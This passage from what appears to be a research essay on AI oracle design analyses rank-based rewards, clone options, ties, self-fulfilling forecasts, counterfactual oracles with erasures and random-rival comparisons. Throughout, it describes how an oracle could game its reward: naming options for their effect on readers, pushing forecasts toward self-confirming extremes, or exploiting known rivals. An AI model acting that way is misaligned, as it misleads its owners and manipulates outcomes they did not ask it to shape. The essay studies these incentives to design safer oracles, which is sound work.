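The oracle now chooses Y, even though the prospects of X and Y haven't changed and X is still more likely than not to beat either of the others. The choice changed because half of the random rivals Y faces are now Z, which nobody would want to buy because it does worse than Y every week.

Tideman describes this effect in the Borda count, where a candidate's relative score improves if a new candidate joins the ballot and every voter ranks the new one immediately below. He calls candidates clones if no voter ranks anybody else between them or level with one of them. Y and Z are clones in this sense. Adding more shares that always finish just below Y helps Y further. With k of them, Y's expected reward is (0.4 + k)/(1 + k), which is 0.8 for two and 0.85 for three, while X stays at 0.6. Enough of them can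 overcome a much larger advantage. If X beats Y nine times in ten, nine such shares raise Y to 0.91, and the oracle chooses it over X, which has 0.90. X is safe from any number of them only if it beats Y every time.

An all-or-nothing reward has the opposite fault, since clones take first places from one another. When Tideman was 12, he ran for class treasurer against Michelle and also nominated her best friend, Charlotte. He won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with twelve voters, which can be treated as twelve equally likely weeks. Options a1 and a2 are clones. Option a1 comes first in three weeks, a2 in two, b in four and c in three, so an oracle with an all-or-nothing reward names b. Without a2, a1 comes first in five weeks and the oracle names a1.

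No other reward based on rank avoids the problem. Freeman and colleagues prove that adding clones can change the winner under any voting rule that gives points for places alone, apart from trivial rules that give every place the same points. The 1/r(o) reward gives different points for different places, so the theorem covers it. Some voting methods do resist clones, including the single transferable vote, which eliminates the weakest candidate and passes those votes to each voter's next choice. But transferring votes requires all the ballots, and an oracle's owner sees only one of the possible futures and has to set the reward from that. The oracle then averages these rewards over the futures, and that average still gives points for places alone, so the theorem applies. Basing the reward on the percentage gain does avoid the problem, because share A has an expected gain of 4% whatever else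 is on the list.

Clones can end up in a list without anyone trying to rig the answer. Freeman and colleagues imagine a robot that can cross a stream in rain boots or walk to a bridge. If its list of plans has separate entries for "left boot first" and "right boot first", those entries are clones. Berker and colleagues point out that near-duplicates are easy to add when the candidates are drafts of a text. The same must be true of research proposals or criticisms of a plan. The random comparison in William_S's "Plan Criticism" gives the same expected reward as the rank formula, so listing a dozen wordings of one criticism would affect the choice there too.

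Even clones that are equally good can matter, because they change whom the other options have to beat. Suppose a list contains a brewer, a software company and an oil company. The brewer beats the oil company 60% of the time, the software company beats it 50% of the time, and the software company beats the brewer 70% of the time. The expected rewards are:

Brewer: (0.3 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.45

Software company: (0.7 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.60

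If the list has ten oil companies whose shares move almost as one, they become:

Brewer: (0.3 + 10 × 0.6) / 11 = 0.57

Software company: (0.7 + 10 × 0.5) / 11 = 0.52

The oracle switches from the software company to the brewer. Ten of the brewer's eleven rivals are oil companies, so the oracle is now answering little more than "which of these is most likely to beat an oil company?" Someone who copied the list from a stock exchange with many oil companies might never notice that the question had changed.

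In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (2024), Maskin defends this dependence, arguing that the position of a third option can be informative. In his example, 45% of voters rank x first, z second and y third, while 55% rank y first, x second and z third. The Borda count gives 3, 2 and 1 points for the three places, so x gets 245 points for every hundred voters and y gets 210. If the 45% move z from second place to last, x still has 245 but y rises to 255 and wins, though nobody has changed their mind about x and y. Maskin says that when z lies between x and y on a ballot, the voter's preference between x and y is probably stronger than when z lies outside them. He proves that this holds on average if an observer has no prior reason to distinguish the three candidates. He also shows that the Borda count is the only method that takes this into account while meeting several conditions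 that most voting methods satisfy.

Maskin's argument seems good for a list of research results that judges can only put in order. If thirty other results finish between two of them, the gap in quality is probably large. The argument is much weaker for shares, because the owner can look up the size of the gap. It also fails in the example with X, Y and Z. In the four weeks when Y beats X, Z lies between them, which on Maskin's reasoning suggests that Y won by a wide margin. But Z always finishes just below Y, so its position is no evidence of how far below them X finished. Adding an option because it resembles another breaks his assumption that an observer cannot tell the candidates apart in advance.

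A designer who wants to keep the rank reward can give near-duplicates less weight. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) do this for a common way of training chatbots, in which people choose between pairs of answers and a program learns a reward from their choices. The usual method ranks answers by their average win rate, which is close to a Borda count, and they prove that near-duplicates can distort the learned reward. In their version, an answer counts for less the more it resembles others. They compared the two methods on answers to a single prompt, using language models to both write and judge the answers. Adding near-duplicates changed the usual method's result significantly more than theirs.

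For an oracle, the simplest equivalent is to sort the options into groups, then draw the random rival by picking one of the other groups at random and then a random member of it. In the first example, Y and Z form a group, so each of them faces only X and has an expected reward of 0.4. X has 0.6, so the oracle chooses it again. The ten oil companies would count as one rival to the brewer, and the oracle would again choose the software company. The owner has to settle the groups before the oracle runs, which is easy enough for industries, but people could disagree about whether two research proposals are the same idea.

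### Ties, close finishes and missing results

The formula works only if every option has its own place, but real outcomes often tie. If two of five options tie for the top, each earns 1 if both are placed first, 0.75 if both are placed second, and 0.875 if both get the average place, 1.5. Using the average amounts to counting a tie as half a win, as *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search* does. It also agrees with a proposal by the economist Duncan Black that Tideman describes, in which a candidate gains a point for each candidate below and loses one for each candidate above.

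The oracle's answer can depend on the choice of rule. For example, two shares might be so rarely traded that their prices stay the same all week, while a third is equally likely to rise or fall. Each of the first two shares always ties with the other and beats the third half the time.

| Treatment of ties | Each unmoving share | Share that rises or falls | Oracle's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both get the better place | 0.75 | 0.5 | An unmoving share |
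| Both get the worse place | 0.25 | 0.5 | The share that moves |
| Both get the average place | 0.5 | 0.5 | No preference |

Letting tied options share the better place encourages the oracle to pick something unlikely to stand out, while letting them share the worse place encourages it to gamble. Of the three rules, only giving them the average favours neither here. It also means that the rewards of all the options on a list always average 0.5, so an owner can compare an oracle's record with what choosing at random would have earned. The choice of rule matters most when outcomes are coarse. If a thousand research projects can only "succeed" or "fail" within the year, and 990 fail, almost every comparison is a tie.

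A reward based on rank also distorts the size of the differences between companies. Suppose the weekly gains of a thousand companies follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. Near the middle there are about 100 companies for every percentage point, so a company that does one point better finishes about 100 places higher, and choosing it adds about 0.1 to the oracle's reward. At the top, the winner would typically be a little over one point ahead of the runner-up, but choosing the winner instead adds only 0.001. The oracle therefore gains about a hundred times as much from a point in the middle as from a point at the top, where an investor would presumably want it to pay attention.

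When small measurement errors can change the finishing order, they can also change the oracle's choice. Suppose judges score ten research projects. Project G deserves 2 points, H deserves 1, and the other eight deserve 0. The judges mark every project correctly except G, which is so unusual that they are equally likely to mark it 3 points too high or 3 too low. G's mark is then either 5 or −1, so it is equally likely to come first or last, and its expected rank reward is 0.5. H always beats the eight ordinary projects and beats G half the time, so its expected rank reward is 8.5/9, or about 0.94. If the reward were the mark itself, the errors would average out and the oracle would choose G. With the rank reward, it chooses H, a worse project that is easier to judge.

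The owner also needs a result for every option on the list, including those the oracle didn't choose. Even with published share prices, some results will be missing. If another firm buys a company in March for 30% more than its market price, the company may have no share price in December. An owner who ranks missing companies last gives the oracle a reason to avoid likely takeover targets, which may be among the best investments on the list. It would be better to decide beforehand to use the price the buyer paid.

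For most other lists, the results exist only if somebody produces them. To rank a thousand research projects, for example, the owner would have to fund all of them.

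## What happens when the answer changes the outcome?

Investors who trust an oracle buy the share it names, and their orders push up its price. The share may then finish higher in the ranking than if the oracle had said nothing. Under the rank formula, the oracle gets full credit for the higher finish.

Suppose the share the oracle names would finish third of five if nobody heard the answer, which would earn the oracle 0.5. If buyers lift the share above the two ahead of it, the oracle earns 1. It also earns 1 if the share's price doesn't change but those two fall behind it, perhaps because investors sold them to buy the share the oracle named. The owner wants a share that rises, so they gain nothing from a fall in its rivals, and they lose money if they already hold shares in those rivals.

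The oracle can influence prices only through its choice of name, so it gains most by choosing the option whose price would rise most from being named. That is likely to be a small company whose shares rarely trade. Buy orders worth £1 million could raise a small mining company's share price by a third but would hardly move a large bank's. In Armstrong's sample entry in *Contest*, the programmer invests in the chosen company "discreetly", which should keep the effect on the price small.

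### Answers that make themselves true

Rubi and Johannes describe an oracle so widely trusted that its forecasts move the whole stock market. People buy if it predicts a rise and sell if it predicts a fall, which moves prices in the predicted direction. Either forecast would be correct, so a reward for accuracy doesn't determine which one the oracle gives.

A thought experiment about a perverse donor shows how far such a forecast can stray from what would otherwise have happened. The donor can give a charity anything from £0 to £2 million and has already written a cheque for £1 million, but first asks the charity to predict the amount. The donor then tears up the cheque and writes a new one for £1 less than the prediction. The only accurate prediction is £0, so an accurate prediction leaves the charity with nothing. If the donor instead gives £1 more than the prediction, the only accurate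 prediction is £2 million. The original amount doesn't affect either result. An oracle rewarded for accuracy would change the donation by £1 million to avoid an error of £1.

Few donors behave like this, but a forecast can have a large effect if it suggests a new course of action. Suppose a company usually makes £100,000 a year and its owner asks an AI to predict next year's profit. If the AI answers "zero", the owner may assume disaster is coming and close the business, which makes the answer correct. If it answers "£10 million", the owner may look for the one risky project that could earn so much and put all the company's money into it. Even with a harmless-looking list of just "zero", "£100,000" and "£10 million", the AI's choice could decide whether the company survives.

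Sometimes no accurate forecast exists. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example about Covid-19. If the forecast puts the chance of a surge in cases above 50%, the government imposes social distancing and there is no surge. If the forecast is 50% or lower, the government does nothing and the surge comes. Every forecast is wrong because the government's response changes abruptly at 50%. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses a standard theorem about continuous functions to show that at least one accurate forecast must exist if a small change in the forecast always causes only a small change in the probability of the event.

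An announcement can come true at first and later prove wrong. When a famous investor announces a purchase of shares at $30, imitators may push the price to $33 within days, but if the company's earnings disappoint, the price falls again. A warning can also become wrong because people act on it. Suppose the investor says that private equity (funds that buy into companies not traded on an exchange) is a bad investment. Others withdraw their money, so the funds can afford only their best prospects, and the return on what they still buy rises.

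The length of the episode determines which of these effects count toward the oracle's reward. A reward given after a week reflects the imitators' buying and little else. After five years, the company's earnings probably affect the reward much more than that early buying does. A longer episode therefore weakens the oracle's motive to pick a share because naming it will raise its price, but the owner has to wait longer for the score.

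It is hard to measure how often forecasts change the outcomes they predict. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) looks at public prices in prediction markets, where people bet on events such as elections. It argues that a price influences the result only if it becomes common knowledge and remains so for long enough to organise people's behaviour. Even then, the price can push the result in either direction. For example, a high price may hurt the favourite if its supporters stay at home because they expect to win, or if the losing side campaigns harder.

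*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) shows the effect in individuals. Participants repeatedly chose between taking one box and taking two, while an AI predicted their choice. They weren't told that the AI made the same prediction every time. When it always predicted that they would take both boxes, its accuracy rose significantly over the task because people adapted to it. When it always predicted one box, its accuracy stayed roughly the same. A laboratory game is weak evidence about markets, but this one shows that a forecaster's record can improve even if the forecaster doesn't, so someone who judged this AI by its record would have overrated it.

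### Is the best answer the same when people read it?

Armstrong and O'Rorke suggest a test for whether a question suits a non-counterfactual oracle. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), an earlier version of their paper, they call a question top answer preserving if

argmax E[R(o′) | o = ∅] = argmax E[R(o′)]

Here o is the oracle's answer, ∅ is a blank answer that stands for saying nothing, and o′ is any option on the list. E is the expected value, and "argmax" picks the option with the highest expected value. The left side is the option that would score best if the oracle said nothing. The right side is the option that scores best when people read the answer, so each option is scored as though the oracle had named it. If the two sides match, the non-counterfactual oracle gives the same answer as a counterfactual one.

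Suppose an oracle chooses among three shares and earns a rank reward. The table gives each share's expected reward under three arrangements. In the last two columns, each share's expected reward is calculated as if the oracle had named that share.

| Share | Nobody reads the answer | Only the owner reads it | A newspaper prints it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large bank | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Retailer | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
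| Small mining company | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.90 |

If only the owner reads the answer, the bank is still the best choice, so the question passes the test. If a newspaper prints it, the mining company becomes the best choice and the question fails. The list and the reward are the same in both cases, so an owner applying the test has to consider who will hear the answer as well as how they worded the question.

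A question always passes if its answer doesn't affect the outcome, as with an earthquake. Armstrong and O'Rorke think the worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely possibility likely just by naming it. The newspaper does this for the mining company, whose expected reward triples.

But a question can pass the test and still be dangerous to ask. Suppose a list contains three banks, and the oracle earns 1 if the bank it names fails within a year. If nobody hears the answer, their chances of failing are 5%, 2% and 1%. If the oracle names one of them in public, frightened customers withdraw their money, and the named bank's chance of failing rises to 60%, 40% or 30%. The first bank is the best answer in both cases, so the question is top answer preserving, but naming that bank makes it twelve times as likely to fail. A counterfactual oracle would name the same bank and, if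 people read its answer, cause the same panic. The test rules out an answer chosen for its influence, but the oracle's answer may still be very influential.

The test also protects only the top answer. An owner who wanted the three best shares could not rely on the second and third, because publicity might have changed their order.

The test is hard to apply because its left side describes a world in which nobody reads the answer. An owner who knew the first column of the table would already know which share to buy. In practice the owner can only judge roughly, for instance from how many people will hear the answer and how much money those people have. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, suggests measuring a forecast's influence by comparing two predictions of the next observation, one that assumes an erasure and one that doesn't. A large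 gap means that the prediction could strongly affect events. For a list, though, this would require a counterfactual oracle's answer to the same question, and an owner who had that answer could just use it.

Silence can also affect the outcome. If an oracle names a shaky bank every month and then one month names none, customers may conclude that all the banks are safe, or that someone suppressed the answer. A blank answer is therefore a poor substitute for having no oracle, unless people are used to blank answers.

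The test fits descriptions much better than advice. If the oracle gives a blank answer in "Consequentialist", people carry out none of the actions, so no option has any consequences for the judges to score. "Pre-Crime 2" has the same problem, because without an answer there is no search and no crime for the investigators to detect. Both questions fail the test, but it would be strange to reject them for that, since advice is meant to change what happens. For advice, the owner should worry less about whether the answer has an effect than about whether the reward measures the effect they want.

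### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

A counterfactual oracle does not need the test. If E is an erasure, its reward is

R′ = I_E × R

where I_E is an indicator, which equals 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't. With an erasure in one episode out of twenty, naming the bank in the table above has an expected reward of 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.035, and naming the mining company 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015. The figures for the newspaper never enter the sum, because they apply only when I_E is 0. Making erasures rarer lowers every option's expected reward in the same proportion, so the oracle still names the bank.

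Armstrong and O'Rorke tested a counterfactual oracle on 26 fictional companies. The oracle was a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. They told it which company they were asking about and trained it to predict that company's profit. In an erasure, when nobody saw the prediction, company 1 made a profit of 25, company 2 made 24, and so on down to 0 for company 26. If people saw the prediction, the profit was 70% of that figure plus 60% of the prediction. For example, if a company would have made 6 in an erasure and people saw a prediction of 6, it made 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8.

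The network learned only from erasures, and its error in those cases fell to zero. It still made errors in the other cases because it was predicting what would have happened if nobody had seen the prediction. For a company whose undisturbed profit is x, a fully trained network predicts x, but under the rule the real profit is 1.3x. If each company comes up equally often, the average squared error in these cases is about 19.

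A network rewarded for accuracy in the cases people see would have to find a prediction p that agrees with its own effect:

p = 0.7x + 0.6p

0.4p = 0.7x

p = 1.75x

For the company with an undisturbed profit of 6, it would predict 10.5, and the profit would be 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5. Every profit would be 75% higher than without a prediction, but the companies would stay in the same order. The prediction of 6 is a better guide to the company's ordinary business than 10.5, but a worse guide to the profit in next year's accounts. The experiment illustrates this difference well, but it is a weak test of safety because the network could influence things only through a formula the experimenters had written.

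An oracle scored on real outcomes describes the world people live in, and it also gets far more feedback than a counterfactual oracle. If erasures happen in one episode out of twenty, a counterfactual oracle needs 10,000 episodes to learn from 500 scores, while a non-counterfactual oracle gets a score in every episode. Rubi and Johannes list expensive, slow training among the drawbacks of the counterfactual design.

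Another advantage is that people don't have to avoid consulting other oracles after an answer is erased. They still want an answer at that point, and they may put the same question to a second oracle. Armstrong and O'Rorke warn against this because the first oracle can anticipate it. The first oracle would then predict a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer, and that answer may be self-confirming. Asking the same oracle a rephrased question causes a similar problem.

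A careful owner could avoid both mistakes but couldn't stop others from using oracles. Rubi and Johannes imagine two AI companies that each ask a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle assumes that nobody will read its own answer, but knows that people will read the other's. Each therefore adjusts its forecast to the other's, and the two can settle only on self-confirming forecasts. When many such oracles are in use, hiding one answer changes very little, so the counterfactual design loses most of its benefit.

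Scoring the oracle against real outcomes has these advantages, but it also gives the oracle a motive to influence those outcomes. Erasing the answer removes that motive completely if nothing else leaks, whereas a list of options only limits how the oracle can act on it.

### Turning a list oracle into a counterfactual one

An entrant in *Contest* proposed a way to combine the two designs. The oracle picks an option o from the list as usual. In most episodes people read its answer and it earns nothing. In an erasure, they draw an option l from the same list by lot, act on it, and work out the reward R(l). The oracle's own reward is then

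R′(o) = R(l) if o = l, and −∞ otherwise

The entrant got the idea from the post's example about funding research teams. In the counterfactual version, people who don't see the answer fund two randomly chosen teams and compare them. This solves the problem that blank answers cause for advice, because people still act when the answer is erased, though not on the oracle's recommendation.

As written, the formula doesn't work. With 20 options, the lot matches the oracle's choice one time in 20, so the expected reward in an erasure is

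(1/20) × R(o) + (19/20) × (−∞) = −∞

This is the same for every option, so the oracle has no reason to prefer the best one. The remedy is to give 0 for a mismatch:

(1/|L|) × R(o) + ((|L| − 1)/|L|) × 0 = R(o)/|L|

Each option's expected reward is now its ordinary expected reward divided by the same number, so the oracle picks the best option. For the three shares in the table, the expected rewards in an erasure are about 0.23, 0.17 and 0.10, so the oracle names the bank. Any finite penalty for a mismatch would also work, because a mismatch is equally likely whichever option the oracle picks. But if the oracle can decline to answer and receive 0, it may prefer to do so unless a mismatch earns 0 and R is never negative.

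The lot has to give each share an equal chance. If people drew the retailer half the time and each of the other two shares a quarter of the time, the expected reward would be 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.25 for the retailer and 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.175 for the bank. The oracle would then name the retailer because people drew it more often.

Even with this correction, useful scores are very rare. If one episode in 20 is an erasure and the list has 20 options, an erasure in which the lot matches the oracle's choice happens in one episode in 400. With 1,000 options, it is one in 20,000. The entrant saw this as an advantage, since people would hardly ever have to evaluate an answer. They could run a series of oracles, for example to get advice on designing a better processor, and would usually finish before an erasure stopped them. Rare scoring makes sense for an oracle that already understands its reward, but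 an oracle that has to learn from its scores would take far too long.

The entrant did not think a converted oracle would be any safer than the original, though a series of its answers might be much safer than one long answer from a single oracle. That seems to understate the benefit of the conversion, which removes the motive to name an option because of its effect on readers. In an erasure, people who fund a research team have not seen a recommendation from the oracle, so a recommendation cannot help the team attract staff or money. The score still includes the effect of funding the team. But people who know that they drew the team by lot may support it less than one the oracle had recommended, so the score could poorly predict what happens in an ordinary episode.

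### What researchers have proved about forecasts that affect events

Many questions call for a probability, and the options on a list can be probabilities. The usual reward for a forecast is a proper scoring rule, a score whose expected value is highest when the forecaster reports what it actually believes. This holds only if the forecast does not affect the event. Researchers call forecasts that do affect it performative, and the study of them performative prediction.

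The quadratic score is a common proper scoring rule. Its penalty is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the probability of an event is 30% plus half the forecast.

| Forecast | Actual probability | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 0.26 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| 80% | 70% | 0.22 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 |

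The only accurate forecast is 60%, but 100% has the lowest penalty. To see why, write p for the forecast and q for the actual probability. The expected penalty is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first part measures the error in the forecast, and the second measures how unpredictable the event is. Moving the forecast from 60% to 100% adds 0.04 to the first part but takes 0.08 off the second. The oracle accepts some inaccuracy to make the event easier to predict. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) considers this motive a serious danger in a powerful system, since a more predictable world may be much worse.

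Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this problem affects every strictly proper scoring rule, not just the quadratic score. A rule is strictly proper if only the forecaster's true belief earns the highest expected score. For each such rule, there are situations with exactly one accurate forecast in which an inaccurate forecast scores better. This can happen even when the probability changes less than the forecast does, as in the table, where changing the forecast by 20 points changes the probability by only 10. The researchers also consider a world whose response to forecasts is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth responses. The best-scoring forecast then has zero chance of being accurate, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of 0 or 1.

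With two outcomes and the quadratic score, the error is at most the strength of the influence multiplied by the forecast's distance from 50%. In the table, the influence is 0.5 and the best-scoring forecast is 50 points from 50%, so the error can be at most 25 points. The actual error is 20 points.

For events with two outcomes, a designer who knows the maximum influence a forecast can have can choose a scoring rule that makes the error as small as they like. But the reward for accuracy then varies enormously with the probability. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half, and they prove that every rule with such a small error has this problem. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In their simulations with five outcomes and the quadratic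 score, the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.10 and exceeded 0.138 in a quarter of the 948 cases. The simulated worlds were simple, so these figures only suggest what might happen in real ones.

In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers respond to the forecast in such a way that 10%, 60% and 90% are all accurate. If an oracle had to choose from a list of only these three forecasts, its expected penalties would be 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. It would have no preference between 10% and 90%, even though a run is unlikely after the first forecast and likely after the second. If the list contained every multiple of 10% from 0 to 100%, the oracle would choose 100%. That forecast raises the chance of a run to 94.6% and has an expected penalty of only 0.054, while the best of the low forecasts, 0%, has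 an expected penalty of 0.081. Someone reviewing the list beforehand would have found nothing suspicious about the 100% option.

Whether a trained oracle would behave like this depends partly on how it learned. Oesterheld and colleagues show that some training methods lead to accurate forecasts under suitable conditions. These methods repeatedly improve the forecast while treating the probabilities it has caused as fixed, so the oracle gets no reward for changing them. If several forecasts would be accurate, the starting point decides which one the oracle reaches. It is harder to tell how an oracle trained on old data would behave because, as Rubi and Johannes note, such data contain no cases in which the oracle's own forecast affected the result. The oracle might learn either to consider its influence or to ignore it.

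They would prefer an oracle that ignores its influence. That is good in a forecaster, but it doesn't suit a non-counterfactual oracle that gives advice. To say which research team deserves funding, the oracle has to consider what a team would do with money it receives because of the oracle's answer.

Later work has looked for scoring rules under which the oracle does best by reporting honestly. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can fail to achieve this even when the oracle gives a separate forecast for each action people might take. Hudson shows that making several forecasters compete for a fixed total score removes their incentive to influence which action people choose. Boeken and colleagues propose estimating how unpredictable the event was and subtracting that part of the penalty. In the example with the table, this would leave a penalty of 0 for the honest forecast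 of 60% and 0.04 for 100%, so the oracle would report 60%.

Their estimate requires at least two results under the same forecast. A hospital could get them by giving one forecast for many similar patients, but the newspaper's bank provides only one result that year, a run or no run. Even with enough results, the score would not distinguish among several accurate forecasts. For the bank, 10%, 60% and 90% would all have a penalty of zero, so the oracle would have no reason to cause or avoid a run.

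## How can a choice be scored when the alternatives were never tried?

A reward based on rank needs a result for every option on the list. When the options are shares, their prices provide these results for free, but Armstrong and O'Rourke also consider a list of research projects in fields such as machine learning, biotechnology and economics. If the owner funds only the project that the oracle names, the others produce nothing. A year later the owner may have two papers and a prototype, but can't tell whether another project would have done better.

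Decision markets have a harder version of this problem. Traders forecast the result of each possible action, and someone uses the forecasts to choose one. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) explains that a strictly proper scoring rule can't evaluate forecasts about actions that nobody took. For example, a trader who wants a city to build a bridge rather than a tunnel can predict that the tunnel would be a disaster. If the city builds the bridge, nobody can prove the trader wrong. One remedy is to choose partly at random, so that every action has some chance of being taken, but then the city will sometimes build the option forecast to be worse.

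The oracle picks one option from the list and makes no forecasts about the others, and the owner always tries the option it picks. The owner therefore lacks only a standard to compare the result with. If research results had a market price, the owner could use that price as the reward and fund only the chosen project. But research results seldom have a market price, and a judge who sees only one project has little to compare it with.

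### A rival drawn by lot

Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding a second project, picked at random from the list, and rewarding the oracle according to how much better its own choice does than the random one. This judgement can be entirely subjective. *Contest* describes a win-or-lose version for a funder with a million possible projects on AI safety. The oracle names team A, and the funder picks team B at random and funds both. If the funder judges after a year that A did better, the oracle earns its reward.

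If a win earns 1 and a loss earns 0, the oracle's expected reward is the chance that its chosen project beats a random rival. This equals its expected reward under the rank formula, so the owner can pose the same question as with a full ranking but fund only two projects. *Sparse Dueling Bandits* (2015), which is about learning from comparisons between pairs of options, calls this substitution the Borda reduction.

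For example, suppose five projects cost £100,000 each and the oracle names the one that is certain to come second. The table shows the oracle's reward if the owner also funds one or more random rivals and scores the oracle by the share of them that its choice beats.

| Rivals funded | Total cost | Possible rewards | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £200,000 | 1 (three times in four) or 0 | 0.75 |
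| 2 | £300,000 | 1 (half the time) or 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | £400,000 | 1 (one time in four) or 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 4, the whole list | £500,000 | 0.75 every time | 0.75 |

The saving is much larger on a long list. Fully ranking a thousand such projects would cost £100 million, while trying only the oracle's choice and one rival would still cost £200,000. *Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits* (2023) also treats comparing an item with every other as impractical when there are many items.

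The cheaper comparison gives a noisier reward. The noise doesn't matter to an oracle that already knows the odds, because it maximises its average reward. But an oracle that has to learn from its rewards would need about 17,000 trials of each option to distinguish a 70% chance of winning from a 69% chance with reasonable confidence. Unreliable judges make learning harder by narrowing the gaps between options. If they pick the wrong project in one comparison out of five, a 75% chance of winning falls to 65%, while a 50% chance stays the same. The noise also makes it hard for the owner to check the oracle, because one that chose at random from the list would still win at least seven times in ten years about 17% of the time.

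### When the short cut changes the question

The two rewards have the same average only if every rival is equally likely to be drawn. Suppose project A beats B 60% of the time and C 50% of the time, while B beats C 90% of the time. With a fair draw, A has an expected reward of 0.55, B has 0.65 and C has 0.30, so the oracle names B. But C is expensive, and the owner might decide to use it as the rival only one time in ten. Then:

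A: 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.59

B: 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.45

The oracle now names A, although none of the projects has changed. An owner who wants to save money would do better to remove C from the list, so that the change is at least visible.

The owner should also draw the rival after the oracle has answered. If the oracle can identify the rival beforehand, it only has to pick a project that will beat that one. Against a weak rival, 900 of 1,000 projects might be sure to win, and the oracle would have no reason to prefer the best of them to the 900th.

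The other condition is that a project's results don't depend on which rival runs beside it. A project that books the only suitable microscope for a whole year harms any rival that needs it, and so wins more often without doing better research. A full ranking makes this problem worse, because a thousand projects running at once would compete for the same staff and equipment. The owner wants to know how a project would do without that competition, so running two projects may be a better test than running a thousand.

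Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest rewarding the oracle by the size of its lead, which can favour a different option than rewarding it for a win. Suppose judges mark projects out of ten, and three projects have expected marks of 6, 5 and 1. Their expected leads over a rival picked at random from the other two are 3, 1.5 and −4.5, so the order is the same as for the marks themselves. The rival is still useful because it cancels out the judges' mood. If a generous panel gives every project two extra points, the leads don't change.

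### What a second project costs

*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) shows roughly what it costs to test research ideas. The study recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea about language processing from either a human expert or an AI. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out the idea and writing a short paper, and earned $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus. Four or five reviewers judged each project for $50 each. At those rates, comparing two projects would cost about $5,800 and comparing all 43 about $123,000, excluding computing.

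Having a panel compare the proposals without doing the research would be much cheaper, but the same study shows why this is risky. Reviewers in an earlier study had scored the ideas before anyone tried them. After researchers carried them out, the AI ideas' overall score fell from 5.4 to 3.4 on a ten-point scale, while the human ideas' score fell only from 4.6 to 4.0. In most cases, the scores before and after the research were weakly correlated. The AI ideas came from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an old model, so the comparison between humans and AI is dated. But the problem with judging proposals has more to do with the reviewers than with the model. If their scores set the reward, the oracle would select proposals that read well.

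The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany has funded jury-chosen and randomly drawn projects side by side. Knoke's *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum* describes the scheme, which began in 2017 and offered grants of up to €120,000 for unusual research ideas. In each round, staff shortlisted 80 to 120 applications and a jury picked the best 15 to 20. The foundation then drew the same number by lottery from all the applications the jury considered fundable, including its favourites. In both groups, 60% of projects led to publications. DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* (2025), a report from a campaign to reform research assessment, adds that patents and later careers were also very similar, and notes that the jury had already screened the lottery pool.

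It is hard to tell from this whether the jury's favourites were no better or the measures were too coarse to show a difference. If the oracle's reward depended only on whether each of two projects published anything, and each had a 60% chance of doing so, 52% of comparisons would be ties. Screening adds to the difficulty, because even a good choice may win only slightly more than half the time against a rival from a strong shortlist. The owner would then need many more comparisons to recognise a good oracle.

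The better the oracle is, the more the owner loses by funding a random second project, because the money could have gone to another good one. An owner who trusts the oracle could fund the random project in only one episode out of ten, chosen at random after the oracle answers, and give no reward in the others. As with rare erasures, this wouldn't change the oracle's choice, but the oracle would learn from the rewards ten times more slowly.

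### Hiding the oracle's choice

The comparison is fair only if people treat both projects alike. In the version in *Contest*, the funder knows that the oracle chose team A. Good researchers may prefer to join A, its staff may work harder, and the judges may expect more of it. The oracle can take these effects into account when it chooses. Suppose that a project in pure mathematics would beat a random rival 65% of the time if nobody knew the oracle's choice and 70% of the time if everybody did. For a project that depends on attracting volunteers, the figures are 55% and 80%. The oracle names the volunteer project, even though it is the weaker of the two when nobody knows the choice.

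How much the label matters probably depends on the funder. A researcher with a grant from the Volkswagen scheme told a conference that nobody at his university cared whether a grant had been awarded by lottery. But Dagmar Simon, who helped evaluate the scheme, attributed this mainly to the foundation's reputation and expected a less well-known funder to have a different experience. People might well be more impressed by a famous oracle's choice than by a jury's.

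"Plan Criticism" is especially vulnerable to this problem. The same people may think about the two criticisms and judge which was more useful, and the entry doesn't require anyone to hide which one the oracle picked. If they trust the oracle, they will look harder for a fatal flaw when they follow up the criticism it picked. That may be sensible, but the reward then partly measures their effort.

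Wei Dai's "Overlooked Comment" hides the oracle's pick among a few random comments, so the judges can't favour it just because the oracle chose it. Nobody can put extra work into it either, because it is already written. The random comments only hide the pick; the reward depends on the judges' marks for the chosen comment and its existing votes. The judges may still guess the pick if one comment in the batch is long and original and the others are jokes or thanks. Hiding the choice also doesn't stop the oracle from picking a comment that sounds wiser than it is.

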